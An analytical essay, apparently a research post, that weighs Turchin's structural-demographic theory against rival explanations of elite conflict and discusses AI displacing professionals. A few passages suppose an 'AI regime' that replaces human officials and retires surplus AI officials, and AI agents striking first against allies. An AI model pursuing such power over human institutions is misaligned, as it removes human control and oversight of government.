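Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, surveyed the wider field that Turchin founded, which applies mathematical models to history. They found 127 works, 35 mainly about SDT. Sixteen of the 35 apply the theory to a case, and only two set out to test it: Georgescu's study, and Turchin and Korotayev's own assessment of the 2010 forecast. Most of the case studies report that the theory fits, without describing what a bad fit would have looked like or listing the other explanations considered.

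The count is a little harsh, because Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos class three studies as applications that also bear on whether the theory is right. Orlandi and colleagues compared the PSI with war and famine as explanations for the revolts in Qing China, and the studies of Poland and Chile both produced results that count against the theory's elite component. Still, it is telling that the unfavorable findings about elites come from researchers who measured them, in Poland, Chile and the United States. In each country the PSI did reasonably well as a general indicator of trouble, or at least rose at the right times, but its elite overproduction component did badly.

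The field is also small. Turchin is an author of 44 of the 127 works, and 19 of the 35 on SDT appeared in *Cliodynamics*, the field's own journal. This means few people without a stake in the theory have tried to disprove it, though the findings may still be right.

Turchin has become more confident. In *America at 250*, which he wrote for the country's anniversary in July 2026, he says he was once unsure whether patterns from older societies would apply to modern states, and that later work showed they do. In his newsletter, he has written that the United States is "now in revolution", a much larger claim than his 2010 forecast of growing instability. Americans have seen riots, an attack on the Capitol and bitter fights between the parties, but the central government has not lost control of its army or its territory the way Charles I did.

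He has also started updating the American data to 2024. He writes that all the main trends worsened between 1975 and 2015, and he wants to know whether any have since reversed. The update is worth doing, particularly if he replaces the calculated elite figures with measured ones. If wages have recovered relative to output and unrest continues, he could attribute the unrest to the surplus of elites, which takes longer to shrink, but only if he can show that the surplus exists.

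A paper on Japan may be a better test than anything on the United States. In September 2025 Georg Orlandi and Turchin published a forecast of Japanese instability up to 2050, which Turchin lists in *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*. They describe in advance how they measure each pressure, which the 2010 letter did not do. They also compare SDT with other explanations and plan to check the results after ten years. They project several outcomes, depending on government policy, so the check will be convincing only if they establish which of those policies Japan adopted before they look at how much unrest there was.

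## Is it the number of aspirants or the way power is shared that splits a ruling group?

Researchers who counted elites in Poland, Chile and the United States found little support for the idea that a surplus caused the unrest there. But ruling groups do split, and there are at least three other possible reasons. Their members may want to outrank each other, however many of them there are. A ruler and his allies may have no way to hold each other to their promises. Or nobody may know who will take over when the ruler dies.

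Real crises usually involve several of these causes, so it helps to imagine a country with ten high offices where the number of aspirants is always thirty.

| Cause of conflict | What should happen while the numbers stay the same | What should reduce the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Too many aspirants | Conflict stays roughly level, unless offices disappear or lose their pay | More offices or fewer aspirants |
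| Desire for rank | People fight over the highest offices even if the losers live well | Smaller differences in honour between offices |
| Promises nobody can enforce | Conflict depends on the balance of power between ruler and allies, and on what they can find out about each other | Ways to check on the ruler, with force behind them |
| Unclear succession | Conflict comes when the ruler is old, ill or dead | A rule that names the heir in advance |

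SDT needs the first two causes, a surplus of candidates and a desire for rank, together, because a surplus of candidates who didn't mind losing would do no harm. The desire for rank presumably changes little from one decade to the next, so by itself it may explain why courtiers compete but not why a quiet court turns violent.

### Promises nobody can enforce

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik classified how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. He excluded natural deaths and constitutional exits such as elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Of the remaining 316 leaders, he could determine how 303 lost power. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303, or 68 per cent. Svolik calls all of these removals coups, whether or not soldiers took part. Popular uprisings removed 32 leaders, and another 30 stepped down under public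 pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

So most of these dictators fell to people who already had high positions, whereas SDT emphasises people who failed to get one. The two groups overlap, since a general who wants to be president is also an aspirant. The count is also about leaders, and a leader can fall without the state breaking down, as Nikita Khrushchev did when Leonid Brezhnev replaced him in 1964.

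Insiders may also have become less dominant since. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, studied 45 cases between 2001 and 2014 in which a leader gained or lost power against the country's rules. They attribute 35 per cent to military coups and 38 per cent to mass protests. They include democracies and count civilian coups separately, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Svolik's.

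In Svolik's explanation, few dictators control enough soldiers, money and followers to rule alone. A dictator needs allies, such as generals or party leaders, and promises them a share of power. No court can enforce this promise, because a court that could overrule the dictator and his allies would have the power they want to keep for themselves. The dictator can therefore gain by taking more than his share. The allies' only effective punishment is to replace him, but they hesitate because the attempt may fail.

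If the dictator gets away with one power grab, he is stronger for the next. After several, his allies may be too weak to threaten him. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat. A contested autocrat is one whose allies can still threaten him. Stalin started as the first among equals and ended with the power to destroy any Soviet official. Established autocrats are rarely overthrown by their own allies. Stalin died of a stroke, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein. Svolik's earlier paper, *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), modelled this contest between a dictator who grabs power and a coalition that threatens a coup to stop him.

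Secrecy makes the contest more dangerous. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) models a regime that has benefits to share in good times and none in a crisis. Allies who receive nothing can't tell whether there is a crisis or the ruler has kept everything. If they always accepted a crisis as an excuse, he could keep the benefits every time. To deter him, they have to be willing to revolt when the benefits stop, so they will sometimes revolt against a ruler who was telling the truth.

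Each ally in the model can support the ruler or join a challenger:

| | Rebellion fails | Rebellion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ally supports the ruler | b | 0 |
| Ally joins the challenger | θ − r | θ |

Here b is what the ruler gives the ally, θ is what the challenger offers, and r is the punishment for joining a failed rebellion. A rebellion succeeds if more than a certain share of the allies join, which we can call p. Because they can only discuss such things in secret, each ally has a slightly different impression of the challenger's offer. An ally who is just undecided can't tell whether most of the others are more tempted than he is or less. For him, any turnout is equally likely, so the rebellion fails with probability p. Supporting the ruler is then worth p × b on average, and rebelling is worth θ − p × r. These are equal when:

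θ = p × (b + r)

An ally rebels if he thinks the challenger's offer is better than this. Suppose a rebellion needs half the allies, and b and r are both 1. The challenger then has to offer more than 1. If the ruler stops paying, b falls to 0 and an offer above 0.5 is enough. The formula is the same whether the ruler stole the money or a recession wiped it out.

The formula doesn't include the number of aspirants, but a surplus of them could affect the result indirectly. If many people would gladly take an ally's place, the ruler can presumably pay each ally less, which lowers b and makes a challenger's offer more attractive. So elite overproduction might worsen a commitment problem, but the problem can exist without it.

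If secrecy causes unnecessary revolts, then a politburo, ruling council or legislature should make them rarer, even with the same people competing for the same posts. Such bodies meet regularly and follow known rules, so the ruler's allies learn more about what the government is doing and notice when the ruler breaks them. Boix and Svolik predict that rulers with such institutions will last longer and be less vulnerable to economic downturns, and they find support for this in data on dictators' time in office. The evidence doesn't fully settle whether the institutions cause the stability, because a regime that is stable for other reasons will also find it easier to keep a legislature going.

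Institutions can reveal a leader's power grab, but the leader's allies still have to be strong enough to punish it. China's rules for collective leadership worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who faced allies of similar strength. They did not restrain Mao Zedong or Deng Xiaoping, who had far more authority than anyone around them. The rules have since weakened again. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023.

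### Who comes next?

Even a trustworthy ruler can't keep his promises after he dies. If his allies don't know who will succeed him, they have reason to prepare for a struggle and perhaps start it early. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) call this the coordination problem. Naming an heir solves it but creates what they call the crown-prince problem, because the heir gains if the ruler's reign ends early and can gather supporters in the meantime. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, under which the oldest son inherits, deals with both problems because everyone knows who the heir is and he is young enough to wait.

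Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with two other systems. In elective monarchies, a small elite chose the king, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, the throne went to the king's brothers before any of his sons. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic opponents murdered them or forced them to abdicate, or if they died in a civil war.

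| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

At any given point in a reign, the risk of deposition was 75 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. It was still 63 per cent lower after allowing for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. Primogeniture might have spread mainly to countries whose kings were already secure, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared each state only with itself over time. This was possible because twelve states changed their succession rule. In that comparison, the risk was about two-thirds lower under primogeniture.

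These figures may be somewhat too favourable to primogeniture. A succession law counted only if it led to at least one orderly succession and the new monarch survived his first year. If a state tried primogeniture and it failed at once, the trouble counted against the older system. Kokkonen and Sundell got similar results with a measure based on what states did in practice, but that measure was based on long periods of primogeniture, so it also tended to leave out the failures. I doubt this bias explains most of such a large difference.

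*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (Opalo, 2020) describes a study of 28 states over 800 years, which found that civil war became much more likely after a monarch died naturally. Because natural deaths come largely by chance, a brewing war is unlikely to have caused the succession. Wars of succession also declined sharply when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

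This is hard to explain by the number of aspirants alone. Every system had one throne, and a new succession law changes which of the living princes has the best claim without changing how many there are. Agnatic seniority also made it clear who came next, yet kings under it fell at least as often as elected ones, probably because a brother of about the king's age might never rule if he waited. The number of aspirants may still have played some part, since seniority left brothers and cousins waiting behind the heir, and nobody has counted how many of them wanted the throne.

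Kokkonen and Sundell also found that kings succeeded by a brother were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as kings succeeded by a son. This is weaker evidence for the crown-prince problem, because rebels who overthrow a king have good reason not to crown his son.

Primogeniture could put a child or a fool on the throne. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, which summarises a later book, notes that election and inheritance by brothers produced adult kings who were readier for battle. Foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than elsewhere in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, but fewer after that.

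The evidence on parliaments is less clear. Rulers of states with a parliament faced about half the risk of being deposed that rulers of states without one did, which fits Svolik's argument that institutions help rulers and elites share power. But the difference disappeared when Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself at other times. Perhaps states that developed parliaments were safer for their kings anyway.

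### Institutions as a warning sign

Goldstone has also put much more weight on institutions in his later work. In 2010 he and his colleagues published *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, which uses four variables: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. They compared countries that became unstable with randomly chosen countries that didn't. Regime type was the best predictor, and partial democracies with factionalism were at especially high risk. These countries have some real political competition, but their parties or ethnic groups mostly pursue power for their own members. Factionalism here describes a country's politics in general, which is broader than a split inside a ruling body.

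The model is partly compatible with Goldstone's earlier emphasis on population growth, because he thinks the same pressure can have different results in countries with different institutions. For instance, he argues that nineteenth-century European monarchies faced familiar pressures from population growth, but that revolts destroyed fewer of them because their finances were stronger.

Still, the 2010 model forecasts instability without counting elites or aspirants. This may be partly because it compares countries in a single year instead of following one kingdom over two centuries, during which population can change more than institutions do. Institutions differ enormously among the world's countries, so they help identify which ones are in danger.

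We also can't use the model to find out why factions form. A country already split into hostile political factions is almost by definition closer to a crisis, but those factions might exist because there are too many aspirants, because nobody trusts the other side to give up power after winning, or because of an old ethnic conflict.

The indicator did less well when Beger and colleagues adapted the model to make monthly forecasts of irregular leadership changes in up to 168 countries. They replaced it with a simpler rating of political competition, which gave better results. That rating is hard to interpret as a measure of factionalism, because it runs from repressed to fully open competition and puts factional politics in the middle.

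Beger and colleagues then combined seven models into one forecast, weighting each by how accurate it was and how much it added to the others. The adapted model received a weight of 0.6 per cent, while a model based mainly on repression at home and unrest in neighbouring countries received 68 per cent. Even so, in a test on yearly data, the adapted model had a 92 per cent chance of giving a higher risk to a country where an irregular change occurred than to one where none did. Their findings don't refute the original model, because they used a loose version of it to predict a different kind of event. But the results do suggest that partial democracy with factionalism isn't a reliable warning of every kind of political crisis.

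### Foreign pressure and ideology

Theda Skocpol, Goldstone's early critic, traced revolutions to competition between states. As Goldstone describes her theory, this competition brings a government into conflict with its own elites, and peasants can then revolt successfully where landlords live away from their estates. Skocpol assumed that peasants and workers always had plenty of grievances, so she did not need falling wages to explain when revolutions occurred. She also did not need a surplus of aspirants, because a ruling group of constant size can split over who should pay for a war.

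Kokkonen and Sundell have some evidence that foreign pressure makes internal conflict more likely. A king's risk of being deposed by domestic opponents was 39 per cent higher for each additional monarch whom foreigners had deposed in the same state and century. They caution that their measure also reflects how weak the state was, and weak states are vulnerable to both foreign and domestic enemies. In Qing China, the number of foreign wars did not predict internal wars, so foreign pressure doesn't always have this effect.

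Ideology is another rival explanation. By the late 1970s, historians such as François Furet and Keith Baker were explaining the French Revolution by a radical change in political culture, and had little interest in population. Goldstone himself, in a 2001 review of the field, listed ideology and leadership alongside foreign pressure and elite conflict as things that produce a revolution once a regime has weakened. The original theory left open what people fight about, such as the Church in England, and ideology can help explain this.

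If ideology is the cause, conflict should grow as the goals of a government's members diverge, even if the number of aspirants stays the same. Two ministers who don't care about titles or money can still fight over religion.

### Which causes need ambition?

A surplus of aspirants is dangerous only if they mind losing. If nobody wanted office for its honour or income, having thirty qualified people for ten posts would just give the government plenty of replacements.

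The problem of unenforceable promises can arise under much weaker assumptions. Boix and Svolik allow that allies may value a share of power for ideological reasons as well as for money, so the payoffs in their model could represent how well an ally's cause does under each ruler. Suppose a general wants nothing for himself but believes the ruler will lose a war if left unchecked. If the ruler may be about to dismiss him, he has reason to act first, and a ruler who suspects this has reason to dismiss him sooner. Any agents, including AI systems, could end up in this position if they want different outcomes, can't verify what the others will do and can gain by striking first. If they all wanted exactly the same outcome and knew it, they would have no reason to break the agreement.

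Succession involves both kinds of cause. The crown-prince problem depends on an heir who is impatient to rule. But allies can fail to agree on a successor even if none of them wants the job, because each may fear what another's candidate would do. Fear, like ambition, can also lead possible heirs to seize power. Montesquieu, whom Kokkonen and Sundell cite, observed that they have more reason to do so when they expect the winner to imprison or kill the losers.

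This division rests on reasoning about the models, since all the evidence comes from human governments and no one has observed a ruling group without ambition. Some evidence suggests, though, that ambitious people can share power if they trust each other. Dictators who depend on an army always face the danger that it will overthrow them, yet regimes founded by rebels tend to last a long time. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that these regimes last because a rebel leader has to give his commanders real control to win. After years of fighting together, they have good reason to believe each other's promises. Presumably that trust is hard to pass on to successors who didn't fight.

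## How does a surplus of elites come to an end?

*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) contrasts England, where surviving workers gained wealth and rights after the Black Death, with Egypt, where the rulers turned to repression. But the English workers' gains did not prevent nobles from killing each other in the Wars of the Roses a century later.

Turchin and Nefedov see no contradiction here, because the plague had left too many lords for the remaining tenants to support. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Secular Cycles* points out that nobles tend to survive such disasters. Better living standards for the poor take recruits away from a rebellion, but on this view the nobles keep fighting until there are fewer of them or they expect less.

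### Ways to shrink the surplus

| What happens | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Elites die in war or on the scaffold | Wars of the Roses | Heirs want revenge and their family's land |
| They go into exile or emigrate | Britons leaving for Canada and Australia | They need somewhere to go |
| They lose their rank | Russian gentry after 1861 | Ruined families may turn radical |
| Fewer people seek elite places | United States after the New Deal | It can take a generation or more |
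| The state creates new posts | Rome's tribunes of the plebs | The highest posts stay scarce |
| The state conquers territory | Roman colonies in Italy | Relief ends when expansion does |

Conquest can also destroy an elite, as the Norman Conquest destroyed most of England's Anglo-Saxon nobility after 1066. But elites lose their rank much more often than they are slaughtered. According to Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025), nearly two-thirds of past crises pushed large numbers of elites into the commoner class. Turchin's *End Times* estimates that about one-sixth of crises involved an attempt to exterminate an elite group. At first, however, loss of rank may only turn elites into counter-elites.

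### The Wars of the Roses

Lancaster and York, two branches of the royal family, fought over the English throne between 1455 and 1487. England had just lost Normandy and Gascony, and with them the estates, commands and offices that had supported many English lords and soldiers. So the number of positions fell shortly before the fighting began, as SDT would predict. But England also had a weak king, Henry VI, who suffered a mental collapse in 1453, and a rival with a good claim to replace him, which was a dangerous combination regardless of the number of nobles.

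The winners of battles often executed captured lords, and Parliament confiscated the estates of the losing side, although many families later recovered theirs. *End Times* uses wine imports to show how far the elite shrank, because the rich drank wine while most people drank ale. England imported about 20,000 tuns (large barrels) a year at the peak, and fewer than 5,000 by the end of the wars. The elite may have shrunk by less than this three-quarters fall in imports, because the population had fallen by about half since 1300, so the drop per head was closer to a half. Most of the wine also came from Gascony, so losing the province would have disrupted the trade even if every noble family had survived.

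War may not have been the main reason the nobility shrank. The historian K. B. McFarlane found that between 1300 and 1500 about a quarter of noble families died out in the male line every twenty-five years, and that the rate was not unusually high during the wars. At that rate, a nobility that admitted no new families would halve in about sixty years without any fighting. Kings normally promoted new families to replace those that died out, but Henry VII, who won the throne in 1485, created few new peers and used heavy financial bonds to control the existing ones.

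The elites who remained seem to have been comfortable. Turchin and Nefedov estimate that a lesser gentleman could buy much more wheat in 1500 than on the eve of the next civil war. This fits the claim that peace returned when the elite was smaller and richer. But the wars had also killed most of the strong rival claimants to the throne, and Henry married the daughter of a Yorkist king. A settled succession might have brought peace even if the number of nobles had not changed.

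### The United States from the Progressive Era to the 1950s

In *Crises Averted* (2025), Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, including Turchin, examine four countries that seemed to be heading for breakdown and escaped the worst: early republican Rome, Britain in the early nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States between 1914 and 1939. In the United States, decades of strikes and riots led up to a small war in the Colorado coalfields in 1913 and 1914, but no second civil war followed.

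Some of the change began before the First World War. In 1902 Theodore Roosevelt's government mediated a coal strike with the help of the banker J. P. Morgan, and relative wages began to rise in the same decade. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a part-owner of the Colorado mines, began promoting elected worker representatives after the violence there. During the Great Depression, Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal added public works, pensions, unemployment insurance and a legal right to bargain collectively.

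All this mainly helped workers, but some measures affected elites more directly. The federal income tax began in 1913, and by the 1950s its top rate was about 91 per cent, which made it much harder to build a new fortune from income. The Immigration Act of 1924 reduced the supply of cheap labour. Several leading universities tightened their admissions in the 1920s, largely on class and ethnic grounds, which kept out many aspirants.

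Higher wages and taxes probably did more to calm elite competition than restricting access to universities did. In *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) argue that people fight harder to enter the elite when elite and ordinary lives are far apart. If an engineer or a factory foreman can live well, people lose less by failing to reach the top. The G.I. Bill supports this argument. From 1944, it paid for about two million veterans to attend college, and no elite crisis followed, because well-paid jobs were multiplying too. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Turchin says the supply of elites and the number of positions for them were roughly in balance from the New Deal to the late 1970s.

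Reform was only one cause of the decline in great fortunes, though. The crash of 1929 and the Depression ruined many rich families, and two world wars gave the government a reason to raise taxes that the rich might otherwise have blocked. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed. The balance among elites also did not prevent riots, which peaked in America in the late 1960s, when elite competition should have been low. Many of the rioters were black Americans whom the New Deal settlement had largely left out. The state survived that unrest easily, which fits the theory that popular anger rarely brings down a government unless the elite is divided.

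### Britain after 1832

Britain admitted some of its aspirants to political power. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to smaller landowners and some townspeople, giving manufacturers and professional men who had demanded change a share in Parliament. This left the Chartists, who campaigned from 1838 for votes for all men, with few rich allies. Parliament rejected their petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, yet there was no revolution, so the government can't have kept the peace simply by granting what ordinary people asked for. *Crises Averted* also counts the Poor Law of 1834 among the helpful reforms, but that law made relief for the poor harsher and provoked new protests.

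The government lifted restrictions on emigration in the 1820s and subsidised voyages to Australia and New Zealand, where ambitious men could look for positions that were scarce at home. But Ireland lost a larger share of its people than England did and had more political violence in the late nineteenth century, so emigration can't explain everything. The reforms also created posts for people to run the new boards and inspect the factories. Hoyer and colleagues admit it is hard to tell how many aspirants this satisfied.

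Britain may also have been in less danger than the word "averted" suggests. *Crises Averted* reports rising university enrolments but concludes that fierce competition among elites was mostly absent and the state's financial trouble was fairly minor. In their 2026 brief, however, Hoyer and colleagues describe British debt in the same period as "skyrocketing". If the earlier account is right, only popular immiseration was severe, and SDT would not have predicted a breakdown.

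### What the Seshat database shows

The broadest evidence on how crises end comes from Seshat, a databank of past societies that Turchin helped to found. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes Seshat's crisis database, which covers 168 cases from prehistory to the industrial age. The researchers asked historians and searched the literature for periods when unrest or institutional failure seemed to be rising compared with the previous fifty years or so. They found about 250 such periods and dropped those with too little information.

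The researchers checked each crisis for fifteen possible consequences, including civil war, conquest, an epidemic, the killing of a ruler and the downward mobility of elites. The crisis's severity score is the number that occurred. This is a simple way to compare very different societies, but it counts the killing of a ruler the same as a civil war, whether the war killed thousands or millions.

According to FJehn's summary of an earlier draft, around half of the crises included a civil war, and about 5 per cent ended in some kind of collapse. Many of the societies that avoided these outcomes suffered invasions, epidemics or coups instead. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but the shortest took less than a year and the longest more than two centuries.

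Turchin's own figures sound worse. In *End Times*, which drew on an earlier set of about a hundred cases, three-quarters of crises ended in revolution, civil war or both. He told the Niskanen Center that perhaps 10 to 15 per cent end well, while Salon (2023) reports his estimate as about one in five. These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because the share of good outcomes depends on the standard used, and avoiding civil war is a much lower standard than ending well.

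Missing information makes the mild cases doubtful. The raw records in Seshat's *Crisis Consequences* mark each outcome as present, absent, inferred or unknown. For the Classic Maya, they mark collapse as present, but civil war, popular uprisings and downward mobility among elites as unknown. Counting unknowns as absent makes badly documented crises look milder than they were. The choice of cases has the opposite effect, because a small crisis that ended quickly may have left no trace. Mild endings were therefore probably more common than the database suggests.

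The more serious limitation here is that the team selected societies that showed signs of trouble, whether or not they had too many elites. Some cases had little obvious connection with a surplus. Teotihuacan, in Mexico, declined after a volcanic winter and long droughts, and the Cambodian kingdom of Chenla split in a quarrel within its royal family. The database therefore can't show how often a surplus of elites ends peacefully.

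Turchin and his colleagues now compare crises to a ginkgo leaf. The narrow stem represents the similar pressures that lead societies into a crisis, and the broad blade represents the many ways out. The database supports the claim about many ways out well. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues found that the consequences of crises were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, and concluded that there is no typical crisis. The claim about similar pressures rests mostly on the case studies, and Teotihuacan and Chenla are hard to reconcile with it.

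The change also narrows SDT's claims. *Crises Averted* says that the theory was designed to explain why pressure builds up, and that it can't explain by itself why some societies escape. In April 2026 Turchin returned to the subject in two newsletter essays called *Cliodynamics of End Times*. The second uses buried coins to track instability. People hide money in dangerous times, and many hoards stay in the ground because the owners die or flee. Counting hoards could show when violence rose and fell without anyone having to decide whether a particular war counts as a civil war.

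### Does reform last?

Russia is the clearest case of a crisis that was only postponed. Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861 although most landowners opposed it. To win enough of them over, he made the peasants pay for their freedom, and many peasants ended up with less or worse land than before. Many landowners failed anyway, and the number of gentry estates fell by 11,000, or 8.4 per cent, between 1862 and 1877. The reform thus left part of the elite without a livelihood and did little for the peasants. A group that included impoverished nobles assassinated the tsar in 1881, and the monarchy fell in 1917.

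Rome did much better. The plebeians won debt relief, land, offices of their own and finally, in 287 BCE, the power to make laws, through a series of protests and concessions. More than 150 years passed before senators murdered the reformer Tiberius Gracchus and a century of civil violence began. By then the conquests that had supplied land for colonists had slowed, and the rich had taken over much of the land meant for ordinary citizens. Turchin puts the usual stable period at about a century and knows of none longer than two, so the Roman settlement was a success by his standards.

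According to SDT's equations, reform can do more than postpone a conflict, but only while it keeps relative wages high. In Russia, the old surplus of elites never went away. The United States seems to have removed one surplus by the 1950s but, if Turchin is right, began producing another in the late 1970s, after the wage and tax policies of the New Deal era had started to weaken.

The four countries do not show how often reform works, because Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues chose them for having turned out fairly well and did not compare them with a matching set of governments that reformed and fell anyway. Late Qing China would belong in that set, since abolishing the examinations helped to bring on the revolution of 1911. All four countries had also been expanding before their crises, which gave them resources that most governments in trouble lack. In the Seshat database, reforms followed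 65 per cent of the crises that included a revolution but only 23 per cent of the others. Part of that gap must arise because the database counts a new constitution as a reform, and revolutionaries usually write one, but reform without a revolution still seems to be uncommon.

*Crises Averted* offers a plausible explanation of why elites resist reform. Reform is easiest early on, when the state has money and the elites are still fairly united, but low wages are then making the elites richer than ever, so they have little reason to change anything. Later they may see the danger, but by then many are losing money and are less willing to give up what they have left. Human elites defend their places even when there are far too many of them, whereas an AI regime might be able to retire its surplus officials without resistance.

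## Could people who lose elite careers to AI threaten the regime that replaced them?

Before an AI regime could retire surplus AI officials, it would have to push out the human ones. By then AI would probably also have taken work from many lawyers, analysts and managers outside government. Turchin argues in his essay *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* (20 November 2023) that people like these are especially dangerous to displace.

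Turchin starts with the horses that cars and tractors replaced. Their number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, with no political effect, because horses are strong but have no social power. He then turns to American men without degrees, who have fared worse than other Americans. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s. Turchin blames this more on lost bargaining power than on labour supply and demand, which is odd because his structural-demographic theory (SDT) starts from an oversupply of labour. Without leaders and organisation, these men could do little except vote for outsiders such as Trump. AI now threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and contacts to lead a revolt.

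New law graduates worry him most. The United States had too many of them before AI, and many owe $160,000 or more. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work, and points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro were lawyers. He expects a shock lasting perhaps a decade, until people have learned to work with the new machines.

The list of lawyers is weak evidence, because lawyers are common among politicians of every kind. Lincoln and Gandhi, both on the list, had successful practices, so they may have gained training in argument and organisation from the law rather than a grievance. The end of China's examinations in 1905 is a better precedent, because Bai and Jia found that people who had prepared for careers that suddenly vanished were more likely to become revolutionaries. But those candidates knew that the government had abolished the examinations.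 A graduate who loses a career to AI may blame a law firm, a technology company or a university, and SDT's prediction depends on people turning against their rulers.

### Who would lead the revolt?

The economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman also expect AI to upset the professional class, but their account suggests that its best-connected members might stay calm. *The End of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) describes Americans who are in the top tenth for wages, income from capital and total income. They make up about 3 per cent of the population, a share that has risen since the early 1980s. On average they each receive $20,548 a year from capital, or over $80,000 for a family of four. Milanović and Gilman call this combination of incomes a safety net, because savings can make up for a lost job and a salary for a bad year on the stock market.

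Some argue that AI is ending the forty-year period in which the same people held the best jobs and much of the capital. If so, the change would split Turchin's educated rebels into two groups. Older professionals have money and connections but less reason to rebel, because they can live without a salary and may even own shares in the companies that replaced them. Recent graduates have debts and a grievance but few contacts. A serious counter-elite would need people from both groups.

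Milanović suggests that leaders could also come from the very rich. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, he imagines a society with a few thousand extremely rich owners at the top and a large population at the bottom whom nobody will employ. He thinks the unemployed would become a political problem at perhaps 15 or 20 per cent of the labour force, even if the state paid them an income. Some owners might then lead them against other owners, as ambitious men did in the late Roman Republic. Investors whose companies AI had made worthless could join them.

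This fits SDT better than a revolt of unemployed lawyers does, because rich rivals compete for a few top positions and can recruit from a discontented population. It also doesn't require mass unemployment. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects AI investment to slow wage growth rather than destroy millions of jobs. In Turchin's equations, low relative wages are enough to increase the number of elites.

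But those equations can't capture the shock in his essay, because they treat all output that doesn't go to workers as elite income. If money moves from lawyers to the owners of AI companies, average elite income stays the same. If the lawyers then drop out of the elite, the calculated pressure goes down.

### Have graduates lost their careers?

By late 2026 there was little sign of the large numbers of jobless graduates that Turchin feared. The New York Fed put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.7 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reported in November that the Fed's updated figure was 5.2 per cent, close to the one Mounk gave for about 2024. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't normally require a degree was 42.5 per cent both times.

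Graduates normally have lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole, but in early 2026 the rate was 5.6 per cent for recent graduates and 4.2 per cent overall, according to Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI is responsible. It uses official survey data for June to August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. If AI were keeping people out of the professions, recent graduates should have lost ground to older graduates, who already have careers, and perhaps to young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu found no significant change relative to either group. The graduates' unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who said they wanted a job but didn't count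 as unemployed, but this broader rate still didn't increase significantly in 2026.

This is good evidence against a large rise in unemployment, but a law graduate who serves coffee counts as employed, and SDT is about people like that. One summer of survey data could also miss a small effect. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) notes that a recent Stanford study found a different result.

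Factors other than AI explain much of young graduates' difficulty finding work. The Daily Upside reports that researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64 per cent of the post-pandemic rise in unemployment among graduates under 29 to remote work, because it makes beginners harder for managers to train. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, blames low hiring in general. Its *Class of 2026* finds that hiring has slowed across industries, and notes that the information sector, thought to be more exposed to AI, employs only 2.3 per cent of young graduates.

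Graduates' beliefs about why they can't find work may matter as much politically as the actual cause. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that many of them blame AI, while economists are unsure. One engineering graduate had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews without an offer. If she concludes that AI took her job, statistical evidence to the contrary won't make her less angry.

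AI could also change professions without emptying them. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it takes over the easy ones, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises. If it takes over the hardest ones, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall. For SDT, the first case looks more dangerous because elite positions become more valuable while fewer people can get them. In the second, more people can enter the profession, but the lower pay could anger those already in it.

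### Can students avoid the surplus?

Undergraduate enrolment in US computing programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, after years of growth, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Press coverage connects the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. If that is right, would-be elites change course, sometimes quickly, which should shrink a surplus. The theory's equation for elite numbers has no term for this, because people in the model don't consider their prospects when choosing a career.

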